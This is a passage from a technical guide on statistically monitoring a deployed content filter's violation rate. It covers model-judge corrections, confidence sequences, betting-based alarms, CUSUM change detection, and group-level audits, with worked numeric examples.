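where *n* is now the number of human labels and *N* the number of messages that only the judge labels. For the filter's violation rate of 0.5%, with 100,000 judge labels and a recall of 90%, 2,000 human labels become as informative as the following number without a judge:

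| Judge's false positive rate | With η = 1 | With the best η |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 2,700 (η = 0.30) |
| 0.1% | 6,200 | 7,200 (η = 0.80) |

Trusting the weaker judge fully is thus worse than not using it at all.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator to build an alarm. At each time step, the monitor estimates the model's risk as above, using its loss in place of the violation rate, and then averages over all steps so far. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average, valid however often one checks, exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level whatever the quality of the judge, provided the monitor chooses each step's η using only earlier data.

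Their experiments used one human label and 15 judge labels per step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the true risk passed the threshold at step 600. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the human labels did so at about step 800. In a task where a language model answered increasingly difficult questions, the risk passed the threshold at step 280. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500 and the human-label monitor at about step 530. Adding the judge labels shortened the delay by 20% in the image task and 12% in the question task.

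The alarm came earlier with better judges. On the question-answering task, it came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest. With η fixed at 1, the weakest judge's alarm came at step 528, practically no earlier than with human labels alone. In other tests, an inaccurate judge with a fixed η delayed the alarm. One reason is that, with a judge, each estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, which loosens the bounds.

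The method looks useful but not transformative. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is probably too high for many operators. The guarantee also needs human labels at every step. Zhang and colleagues offer a version for labels that arrive occasionally, but it fills the gaps with a label-free method and so depends on that method's assumptions.

### Judges that err more in one language

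A correction that works for the whole stream can fail for a single group. Suppose a judge overstates the violation rate by 0.2 points in languages A, B and C, but misses so many violations in D that the measured rate there is 1% when the true rate is 3%. In a proportional audit, D supplies only 2% of the human labels, so the pooled correction subtracts about 0.16 points from every language's rate. D's corrected rate is then 0.84%, which is under the limit.

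*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) derives this bias for experiments that compare two groups. If both groups get the same pooled correction, the estimated difference is wrong by exactly the difference between the judge's average errors in the two groups. The operator should therefore correct each language with its own human labels, which is another reason to give D 500 reviews.

The evidence is mixed on how much the accuracy of model judges differs between groups. In *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026), three model judges typically agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, but agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that model judges often overestimate performance in languages with few resources. By contrast, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations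 for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of annotators from different demographic groups, and none of its 21 tests showed a significant difference in error rates after correction for multiple testing.

The filter's operator can easily copy that paper's check by calculating how often the judge and the human reviewers disagree for each group, then using a chi-squared test to see whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would explain. The operator should do this separately for violations and other messages, because a judge that never found a violation in language D would still agree with reviewers on 97% of the messages in that language.

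A non-significant result doesn't prove that the judge works equally well everywhere. The 500 reviews in D contain only about 15 violations. If the judge catches 10 of them, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 38% to 88%, so the operator needs several weeks of labels to assess the judge.

### Monitoring without labels

Sometimes labels arrive too late to be useful, for instance when a lender has to wait years to see who repays. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, monitor such models with a second model that predicts the first one's errors:

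1. Train the second model on labelled data to predict how large the error will be for each input.
2. On other labelled data, choose a cutoff for the predicted error so that fewer than 20% of the inputs above it are false flags, meaning that their true error is low.
3. In use, track the share of inputs above the cutoff.
4. Subtract the share of false flags found in step 2, and raise an alarm when a lower bound on the result exceeds its original level plus a tolerance.

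The second model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it ranks most large errors above most small ones. But the guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags don't become a larger share of all inputs after deployment. When Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption using the true labels, it held in about half of the shifts. In the rest, the share usually rose by less than one percentage point. That may be negligible for a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but the filter's limit is only one percentage point.

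On artificial shifts in four datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, 2% of its alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from this monitor is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs. Its weaker assumption allows false flags to increase, as long as the large errors the monitor misses are at least as common as the extra false flags. Checking this also requires labels. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, this monitor never raised an alarm.

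No label-free method can detect concept drift if the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose people start using a harmless emoji as a slur, but no more often than before. The messages and the filter's scores look unchanged while the violation rate rises. Many label-free methods reweight old labelled data to match the current inputs, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that they commonly assume there is no concept drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested pure concept drift in two domains, and none of its label-free indicators changed in any window. A random audit would catch the new slur once it appeared in the sample and was read by reviewers who understood it.

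## Deciding when a violation rate has really risen

Even with good labels, the measured violation rate rises and falls by chance, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. An ordinary significance test won't do if the operator repeats it every week. Suppose the true rate sits exactly at its limit, and each week's test uses fresh labels and has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then

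1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

Testing all the labels collected so far, instead of only the newest, makes the weekly results overlap but doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated yes/no results with a known rate of 60% and calculated a standard lower bound that should be too high only 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once per sample, but when they recalculated it as results came in, the share of runs in which it had been too high at some point soon passed 10%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that frequent alerts lead engineers to ignore or disable their monitors.

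The operator could divide the 5% among the tests, for example by giving the *i*-th test a share proportional to 1/*i*². By week 52, a result would have to be significant at about the 0.001% level to raise an alarm. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it gives much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring, because it does not account for how much successive tests have in common.

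### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new label, for which

probability that every interval contains the true value ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is a small chance of error fixed in advance, such as 5%. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the operator can check the interval after every label and stop at any time.

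The price is a wider interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed a sequence that stays less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals while the sample grows by five orders of magnitude. They also give a simple formula, which for yes/no data becomes

observed rate ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2*t*) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/δ)) / *t*)

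after *t* labels. With 10,000 labels and δ = 5%, the margin is 2.1 percentage points whatever the observed rate. That is useless for a limit of 1%, where an ordinary interval would have a margin of 0.2 points. The formula allows for the variance of a 50% rate, but rare violations vary far less. For a filter, the operator should use one of the versions that adapt to the variance in the data.

### The Podkopaev–Ramdas test

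Podkopaev and Ramdas turn confidence sequences into an alarm for harmful shifts:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, a tolerance, and δ, the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From a labelled sample of the original data, calculate an upper bound *U* on the old risk that has at most a δ/2 chance of being too low.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound *L*(*t*) on the risk in use. Take it from a confidence sequence, so that the chance of its ever being too high is at most δ/2.
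4. Raise an alarm if *L*(*t*) > *U* + tolerance.

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, the alarm can go off only if *U* is too low or *L*(*t*) is too high at some point. The chances of these two errors add up to at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts. The test doesn't assume any particular kind of shift. The distribution may even keep changing, as long as the results are independent and the operator uses a suitable bound. *L*(*t*) then bounds the running risk, the average expected loss over all items since monitoring began.

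Uncertainty about the old risk makes the test less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled examples, *U* was about 2.5 points above the estimated old risk. The tolerance was 5 points, so an alarm required evidence that the risk was about 7.5 points above the old estimate. The filter's operator can avoid this by replacing *U* + tolerance with the fixed limit of 1%. Step 2 is then unnecessary, and the lower bound can use all of δ.

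In experiments, the test mostly distinguished harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions, which included blur and zigzag lines, only shifting the digits' position was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently pushed the model past a tolerance of 5 points. The test also reliably caught a gradual harmful drift, which they simulated by raising the share of one class from 25% to 85% in steps.

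They compared this with a monitor that tests for any departure from a stable stream. That monitor missed a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the stream didn't change afterwards. It also responded in much the same way to harmless and harmful slow drifts.

MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* shows how operators can run the test with open-source software. In its example, the upper bound on the old error rate is 8.0%, so a tolerance of 5 points puts the threshold at 13.0%. The software raises no alarm on a stable stream of 800 items, and it detects an abrupt shift soon after it happens and a slow drift later. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues built with model-made labels extends the same test.

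### Testing by betting

Another way to build an alarm is to bet against the claim that the violation rate is within its limit. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with a wealth of 1 and update it after every labelled item:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (z − limit)).

Here z is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe item. The stake λ can change from item to item, but it may depend only on earlier results. It must stay between 0 and 1/limit so that wealth never becomes negative. If the rate never exceeds the limit, no way of choosing stakes makes wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 5%, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20. Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an e-process.

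Suppose the limit is 1%, the true rate is 5% and the stake is always 4. A violation multiplies wealth by 1 + 4 × 0.99 = 4.96, and a safe item multiplies it by 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

0.05 × ln 4.96 + 0.95 × ln 0.96 ≈ 0.041 per item.

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 73 reviewed items. The actual number varies a lot because wealth jumps with each violation. A second violation sets off the alarm if at most 5 items have been safe, a third if at most 44 have, and a fourth if at most 83 have. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the bet is fair.

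The best stake depends on the rate the operator wants to detect. The table gives the approximate number of items reviewed before an alarm, calculated in the same way.

| Stake | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 275 | 120 |
| 2 | 1,470 | 230 | 85 |
| 4 | Probably never | 355 | 73 |

With a stake of 4, wealth tends to shrink at any true rate below about 2.5%, even one above the 1% limit. An operator who doesn't know how bad a failure will be can divide the starting wealth equally among the three stakes and raise the alarm when the total reaches 20. In the worst case, one of the three has to multiply its share by 60 instead of 20. That takes about 100 items at a true rate of 5% and 1,050 at 2%.

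Timans and colleagues instead set each stake with a formula based on the mean and variance of earlier results. The formula seems too cautious for rare violations. With a limit of 1% and an estimated rate of 5%, it gives a stake of 0.8, and an alarm then takes nearly twice as long as it would with a stake of 4.

The operator should enter labels in the order in which the messages were drawn. The guarantee requires that, given all earlier results, the next item's chance of being a violation is no higher than the limit. If reviewers finish the obvious threats first and the operator enters those labels first, the early results will contain too many violations and may cause a false alarm.

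### How the betting test performed

Timans and colleagues tried their method on three streams, with a limit of 10% and δ = 10%. In the first, a model had to recognise images unlike its training data as these became steadily more common. The second consisted of satellite images from 2013 to 2017, given to a model trained on images from earlier years. The third came from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor was wearing out. They monitored about a hundred decision thresholds for the model on each stream.

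They compared betting with a simpler rule that raises an alarm as soon as the average loss exceeds the limit. Each rule used either all past results or only the last 50. The table gives the average detection delay over 50 runs, measured in time steps, with one labelled item per step. The last column gives the share of thresholds for which the simple rule raised false alarms in more than 10% of runs.

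| Stream | Results used | Delay, betting | Delay, simple average | Too many false alarms, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | All | 563 | 408 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar images | Last 50 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | All | 262 | 166 | 2% |
| Satellite images | Last 50 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Ship turbine | All | 1,416 | 1,373 | 0% |
| Ship turbine | Last 50 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

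The betting rule produced no false alarms in these settings. The simple average had a shorter average delay, but partly because an alarm that comes too early counts as a negative delay. Using only recent results shortened the delays for both rules. Timans and colleagues caution that discarding old results can make false alarms more likely, so the absence of false alarms with a window of 50 is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that none will occur.

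### Why a long good record slows the alarm

Like the cumulative rate, any test that uses the whole history can be slow to notice a new failure. Suppose reviewers have checked 10,000 items at a violation rate of 1%, and the rate then jumps to 5%. After *n* more items, the average rate is

(100 + 0.05*n*) / (10,000 + *n*),

which doesn't reach 2% until *n* = 3,333. With 500 reviews a week in language D, that takes almost seven weeks. The Podkopaev–Ramdas test has the same weakness when the rate changes during monitoring, because the running risk is an average of this kind.

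A single bet running from the start can take even longer to detect a rise. At a true rate of 1% and a stake of 4, wealth typically shrinks by about 2.4% per item. After 10,000 items, it is so close to zero that it takes about 6,000 items at 5% to reach 20. Timans and colleagues' adjustable stake reduces these losses by falling to zero whenever the estimated rate is below the limit. But an estimate based on all past results also changes slowly. After 10,000 items at 0.5%, the method doesn't start betting again until it has seen another 1,250 items at 5%.

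### Change detection

Change detection solves this problem by repeatedly starting afresh. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. *CUSUM*, a paper on its use in orthopaedics, traces the method to work by Page in 1954. Doctors have used it for decades. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) designed a chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would score poorly on a standard health check. They used the rates from births in 2001 to 2004 as the baseline for monitoring births in 2005.

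In its betting form, CUSUM never lets old losses hold back a new bet:

CUSUM after item *n* = multiplier for item *n* × max(previous CUSUM, 1).

With a stake of 4, the multipliers are again 4.96 for a violation and 0.96 for a safe item. A classical CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 1% to 4.96% uses the same multipliers. After a long run of safe items, CUSUM is at 0.96, and the next violation raises it to 4.96. If 10 safe items follow, it falls to 3.3, and another violation raises it to 16.4. After 20 more safe items it is 7.2, and a third violation raises it to 35.9. A single bet running from the start might still be close to zero at that point.

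The Shiryaev–Roberts method has a similar formula:

new total = multiplier for item *n* × (previous total + 1).

The Shiryaev–Roberts method is equivalent to starting a new bet of 1 at every item and adding up the wealth of all the bets. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that both this method and CUSUM work with any valid betting scheme. It recommends Shiryaev–Roberts when the two use the same alarm threshold, because the Shiryaev–Roberts total is never lower than CUSUM's and therefore never triggers the alarm later.

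We can judge such a method by its average time to a false alarm and its detection delay. The first is the average number of items before an alarm if nothing has changed, and the second is the number of items between a harmful change and the alarm. Shin and colleagues prove that with a threshold of *c*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *c* items. If the rate stays within its limit, each bet is worth at most 1 on average, so the total after *n* items averages at most *n*. The total therefore takes at least *c* items on average to reach *c*.

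A threshold of 20 is far too low for restarted bets because it guarantees an average of only 20 items between false alarms. If the operator reviews 500 messages a week in language D and accepts one false alarm every two years on average, the threshold should be 52,000. The table shows approximately how long each rule takes to react when the violation rate jumps from 1% to 5% after 10,000 items. All the bets use a stake of 4.

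| Rule | Guarantee against false alarms | Items until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate passes 2% | None | 3,333 |
| One bet from the start, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 6,000 |
| Restarted bets, threshold 52,000 | At least 52,000 items before one, on average | 260 |
| Restarted bets with shrinking starting wealth, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 520 |

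The last rule, an option that Shin and colleagues describe, starts each new bet with less wealth than the one before, so that the starting amounts never total more than 1. In the table, the bet that begins at item *j* starts with 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)). This restores the stronger guarantee, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

If false alarms are equally likely at any time and come an average of 52,000 items apart, or about two years, the chance of one in the first year is about 39%. Restarted bets suit a filter that will run for years and whose operator can tolerate an occasional false alarm. When an alarm would have drastic consequences, such as withdrawing a medical model, limiting the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5% may be worth the longer delay.

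### Other ways to restart

Restarting also works with the Podkopaev–Ramdas test. The operator starts a new test at every item and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has at most a δ chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ items.

*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that starts a new confidence sequence at every step and announces a change when no single value lies in all the current intervals. The method has a similar guarantee and doesn't need a limit. But it also reacts to improvements and to small changes that a limit would allow, so the operator still has to check whether the change is harmful.

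*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied a test of each kind to models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. One test started at a fixed time and had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It looked for a large drop in how strongly the model's scores were related to early repayment. The other restarted every month, looked for any change in that relationship, and would run for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm. On data from January 2016 to August 2025, the fixed-start test never raised an alarm, while the restarted test signalled a decline in April 2018 for a model last trained in 2015. Both results can be right, because a real decline can be too small to trigger the fixed-start test.

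Xu's simulations also suggest that the restarted test's guarantee is very conservative. When the relationship did not change, the test raised a false alarm in only about 2% to 4% of the 116-month runs.

Some operators try to shorten the delay by estimating a lower threshold from past data, but this can cause too many false alarms. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested CUSUM thresholds estimated from 100 periods of normal operation. These thresholds met the false-alarm target in 113 of 135 settings, but in the worst setting false alarms were five times as frequent as intended. A more careful calibration controlled false alarms better but typically made the delay 22% longer in the main test.

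Bets can also adapt to changes that nobody foresaw. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let a program use each new observation to revise its guess about what had changed. They tested this on AI-drafted clinical notes from before and after a known update to the drafting model. The adaptive monitors detected the update much sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. But many doctors said the update had improved the notes, so the shift was probably benign.

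### Choosing the tolerance, the budget and the response

The tolerance should reflect how much harm is acceptable. For medical models, Dolin and colleagues recommend basing it on a clinically meaningful drop in performance. A very small tolerance leads to alarms about trivial changes and requires many labels. With a limit of 1%, detecting a rate of 2% takes about 770 reviews, even with the best stake in the table above.

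Language D needs a second threshold because its violation rate, at 3%, is already above the 1% limit. With a stake of 2, a test against that limit would raise an alarm after about 230 reviews. Once the operator has started work on the problem, further alarms against the same limit add little information. A separate test against a higher threshold, such as 4%, would show whether D was getting worse in the meantime. The 1% limit should stay in force so that the operator doesn't come to accept a bad rate.

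The false-alarm budget depends on how bad an unnecessary investigation would be compared with a late one. With restarted bets, raising the threshold tenfold, from 52,000 to 520,000, makes false alarms rarer and adds only about 56 reviewed items to the delay at a true rate of 5%, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Reviewing those items takes less than a day at 500 reviews a week but ten days at 40 a week, during which language D would have about 1,400 violations. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) similarly warn in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that results from CUSUM charts depend strongly on a hospital's volume and its normal failure rate. An operator who runs a test for every language also has to divide the budget among the tests.

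*KAISEN* illustrates the trade-off with a CUSUM that monitors whether a clinical model treats patients on Medicaid or without insurance less fairly than patients with commercial insurance. In 48 runs on three simulated cohorts, the middle of three thresholds missed 8 of the changes, 7 of them in one cohort, and produced 27 false alarms, all in another. A threshold that works well for one population may therefore work badly for another. According to the paper, a strict threshold can also look faster than it is, because the average delay excludes missed changes.

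The operator should decide on the response before the first alarm. Xu's mortgage models show why different alarms need different responses. If more borrowers repay early because interest rates have fallen, the team adjusts the predicted level. If the scores no longer identify the right borrowers, the team reviews the model itself. For the filter, the operator could respond to an alarm in three steps:

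1. Within a day, check a sample of the violations for labelling errors and a sudden change in how reviewers apply the rule.
2. Compare the miss rate and the share of harmful messages with earlier weeks. If only the harmful share has risen, look for the accounts behind the surge. If the miss rate has risen, restore an earlier version of the filter or send more messages to human reviewers.
3. Record the cause and the action taken, then start a new test.

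The check for labelling errors matters because the statistical guarantees cover only chance in the sampling.

### Why silence doesn't prove safety

A test that hasn't raised an alarm may simply have too few labels. With 40 reviews a week in language D and a true rate of 5%, a new bet would typically take about two weeks to raise an alarm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking of any study that reports no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The filter's operator should publish the equivalent facts next to every "no alarm", including the number of reviews and the smallest rise that the test would probably have caught.

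To show that the rate is below its limit, the operator can reverse the bet:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (limit − z)).

Wealth now grows with every safe item. With a limit of 1% and a stake of 1, it reaches 20 after 302 safe items in a row, only slightly more than the 299 needed for a single test with a fixed sample size. However, one violation would wipe out 99% of the wealth. A stake of 0.5 loses less on each violation. With that stake and a true rate of 0.5%, it takes about 1,900 reviews to show that the rate is below 1%, or nearly four weeks at 500 reviews a week.

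Timans and colleagues stress that this result applies to the future only if the stream doesn't change. A successful test in March can't rule out a failure in April, so the operator has to keep the alarm running and repeat the reversed test with new labels.

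## Raising alarms for several groups at once

The filter handles four languages, so testing each one separately creates four chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising one, the chance that at least one test does is 18.5% if the languages are independent, and can reach 20% if they are not.

The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the groups. Each language gets 1.25%, so the wealth of its bet has to reach 1/0.0125 = 80 instead of 20 before the alarm goes off. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the groups overlap or their rates rise and fall together.

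### What the split costs

The higher threshold adds little delay. In the earlier example, with a true rate of 5% and a stake of 4, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.0413 per reviewed item, so the expected wait rises from

ln 20 / 0.0413 ≈ 73 items to ln 80 / 0.0413 ≈ 106 items per group.

The correction lengthens language D's wait from 1.8 to 2.7 weeks at 40 reviews a week, and from one day to a day and a half at 500. The number of reviews in D therefore affects the wait far more than the correction does.

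Adding groups makes monitoring harder mainly because the same reviewers have to cover all of them. The table divides the 2,000 weekly reviews equally among groups that don't overlap.

| Groups | Threshold | Items until alarm | Reviews per group each week | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 106 | 500 | 1.5 days |
| 20 | 400 | 145 | 100 | 1.5 weeks |
| 100 | 2,000 | 184 | 20 | 9 weeks |

Going from 4 groups to 100 makes the wait 43 times as long. Having fewer reviews per group accounts for a factor of 25, and the higher threshold for a factor of only 1.7.

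The shares don't have to be equal, as long as the operator fixes them beforehand. Suppose the reviews are proportional to traffic, and the operator gives D 3.5% of the error budget and the other languages 0.5% each. D's threshold falls to 29 and its wait falls to 2.0 weeks, more than four days shorter than with equal shares. The other three languages need 128 items instead of 106, but they have more reviews, so their alarms come at most a day later.

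Restarted bets need a similar correction. With 500 reviews a week in each of the four languages, limiting false alarms to one every two years across all four requires raising each threshold from 52,000 to 208,000. This adds about 34 items to the detection delay.

### When the budget doesn't need splitting

Showing that every language is below its limit is different from looking for one that is above it. The operator claims that all four are below only if each language passes its own test. If at least one language is over its limit, the operator can make this claim only when the test for that language wrongly passes it. So if each test has at most a 5% chance of this error, the operator has at most a 5% chance of making the joint claim when it is false. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) applies this classical argument, the intersection–union principle, to tests that allow continuous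 checking.

For the filter, each reversed bet can therefore keep its threshold of 20. At a true rate of 0.5%, each language needs about 1,900 reviews, as before, compared with 2,800 at a threshold of 80. All four languages have to pass, so the operator can make the claim only when the slowest one has passed.

Hait also calculates how much worse it is to monitor an overall figure by adding up separate group intervals than by running a single pooled test. In a simplified case with *J* equally large groups, the combined interval is at least √*J* times as wide as the pooled one, and detecting the same difference takes on the order of *J* times as many labels. With four groups, that means at least twice the width and roughly four times the labels. The operator should therefore monitor the filter's overall violation rate with a fifth, pooled test. Dividing the budget by five instead of four raises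 each threshold to 100, which requires only about five more reviews per language.

### Joint intervals for subgroup accuracy

Sometimes an operator wants intervals for several measures at once, for example to check whether a new model improves overall accuracy without harming a subgroup. Denoodt, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences*, start from the same weighted split of the error budget and then tighten it slightly. A betting confidence sequence bets against every possible value of a measure and excludes a value once the bet against it has won enough. With four equal shares, the usual threshold is 80. Their method lowers it to

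80 − (sum of the other three measures' lowest wealths),

where a measure's lowest wealth is the smallest that any of its bets currently has. The true value's bet must have at least that much, so the operator can count it as evidence already collected.

This refinement takes no more computing than the ordinary split, but the gain may be tiny. In a simulated comparison of two websites on ten measures, the refinement and the ordinary split both detected a difference after 178 batches of data. Two older methods that bound all the measures jointly with a sphere or an ellipsoid needed more than 5,000 batches.

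Denoodt and colleagues also compared two models that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They tracked overall accuracy, a score for the predicted probabilities, and accuracy in four subgroups. After 356 batches, the new model's overall accuracy was significantly higher. After all 509 batches, the interval for this improvement was 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points, but accuracy for women could still have fallen by up to 4%. A team that looked only at the overall result might have released the model without noticing this risk.

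### Why stored tests can't clear an update

Joint intervals still depend on getting new labels. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) explains why testing an update on stored data can fail to replace those labels, however thorough the tests or good the analysis. The paper studies updates to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, but its argument applies equally to a filter.

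Suppose an update to the filter catches every stored harmful message in language D. In one possible future, people keep writing as they did before. In another, they adopt new slang that the update misses. The stored results are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only those results must make the same decision, or choose between decisions with the same probabilities. If the rule abstains with probability *r*, then

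larger of the two error rates ≥ (1 − *r*)/2.

The two errors are deploying the harmful update and holding back the safe one. A rule that abstains 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two futures. Behera and Payal acknowledge that this is a standard statistical argument and say their contribution is a way to test it in software.

The experiment used 272 matched pairs of simulated deployments, each with one safe and one harmful deployment, covering access permissions, scheduling and shared computing capacity. Each pair ran for 50 rounds. All 13,600 stored records matched exactly within the pairs, and nine decision rules made the same decisions for both members of every pair. The design guaranteed this result, so it confirms that no information about the right answer leaked into the records, but it doesn't show how often real deployments are indistinguishable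 in this way.

### Four answers instead of two

Fresh labels can separate the two futures. After the update is in use, Behera and Payal's monitor records whether each labelled outcome was harmful and calculates an interval for every group on a fixed list. With *G* groups and *n* labels in a group, the interval is

observed harm rate ± √(ln(2/α(n)) / (2*n*)), where α(n) = α / (*G* × *n* × (*n* + 1)).

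The α(n) add up to α over all groups and sample sizes, which is why the operator can check at any time. The monitor gives one of four answers:

- **Deploy**, if every group's upper bound is at or below the limit.
- **Hold**, if any group's lower bound is above the limit.
- **Cannot determine**, if neither is true. A listed group without any labels can't pass.
- **Unsupported**, if someone has declared that the labels are a biased sample or that the population has changed.

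With four groups, 1,000 labels in each and α = 5%, the half-width is 9.7 percentage points. The same inequality gives a half-width of 4.3 points for one group checked once at a fixed time. Most of the difference comes from allowing repeated checks, since one group checked continuously would have a half-width of 9.4 points.

This formula is far too crude for the filter because, like the simple confidence sequence described earlier, it allows for the variance of a 50% rate. Even if reviewers never found a violation, bringing every upper bound down to 1% would take about 144,000 labels in each language, or more than five years at 500 reviews a week. The operator could keep the four answers but use betting to decide between them.

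Behera and Payal tested the monitor with a limit of 15%. On the matched pairs, it gave the right answer for all 272 safe and all 272 harmful deployments after 5,000 observations. They counted an answer as right if the monitor gave it in at least 16 of 20 simulated streams. They then varied the difficulty across 18 settings. The true harm rate was 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points from the limit, the rare group supplied 2%, 10% or 50% of the observations, and half or all of the outcomes were available.

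Only 4 of the 18 settings met the standard for reliable decisions within 20,000 observations, and about 70% of all streams were still undecided by then. Rare groups were especially hard to judge. A group with a 2% share supplies 400 of the 20,000 observations, which gives the formula a half-width of at least 14 points, larger than any difference in the sweep. The formula was part of the problem, since a more efficient confidence sequence, which also allows continuous checking, succeeded in 9 of the 18 settings.

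The monitor's guarantee assumes that outcomes are independent, that the harm rate within each group is constant, that the list of groups is fixed in advance, and that whether a label is missing is unrelated to harm. The monitor can't detect violations of these assumptions, such as the bias in early labels when disputed messages take longer to review, so it returns "unsupported" only if someone flags the problem.

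### Letting the auditor choose the groups

A fixed list can miss subgroups that the classifier fails, and SHIFT searches for them only after the labels have been collected. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor choose which subgroup to examine next as results come in. The auditor can be a person, a program or both.

Their method tests two opposed hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum share of the inputs scores at or above a target, such as 85% accuracy. The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of *m* cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on subgroups that score below the target. The audit works as follows:

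1. The auditor chooses a large enough subgroup that looks weak.
2. The auditor draws a random case from it and gets a trusted label.
3. A bet against the model's hypothesis gains wealth if the model was wrong and loses wealth if it was right. If the wealth reaches 20, the model fails the audit.
4. From case *m* onwards, a second bet gains wealth when the model is right. If this one reaches 20 first, the model passes.

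In the simplest version, each case multiplies the first bet's wealth by

probability of the result if accuracy is *q* − δ / probability of the result if accuracy is *q*,

where *q* is the target and δ is a gap chosen beforehand. With *q* = 85% and δ = 25 points, a wrong answer multiplies wealth by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a right one by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the auditor has found a subgroup with 60% accuracy, wealth reaches 20 after about 16 cases.

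This bet needs no correction for the number of subgroups. If every subgroup meets the target, no choice of subgroups makes the auditor's wealth grow on average, so the auditor can move a single bet among any number of them. But a win shows only that at least one subgroup is below the target, not which one or how far below it is.

The second bet has to wait until case *m* because the auditor might still find a failure before then. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could do better than chance any earlier. They also show that both bets can use a threshold of 20, since the two hypotheses can't both be true.

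### How the audits performed

Zhou and colleagues first simulated a model's accuracy on 448 difficult science questions and made it fail in chemistry. They ran each audit 100 times, with at most 250 labels. An auditor who knew where the model failed needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors without this knowledge did much better when they learned from each new label than when they followed a fixed plan. The best version of the bet used an error rate estimated during the audit and allowed for a learning period at the start.

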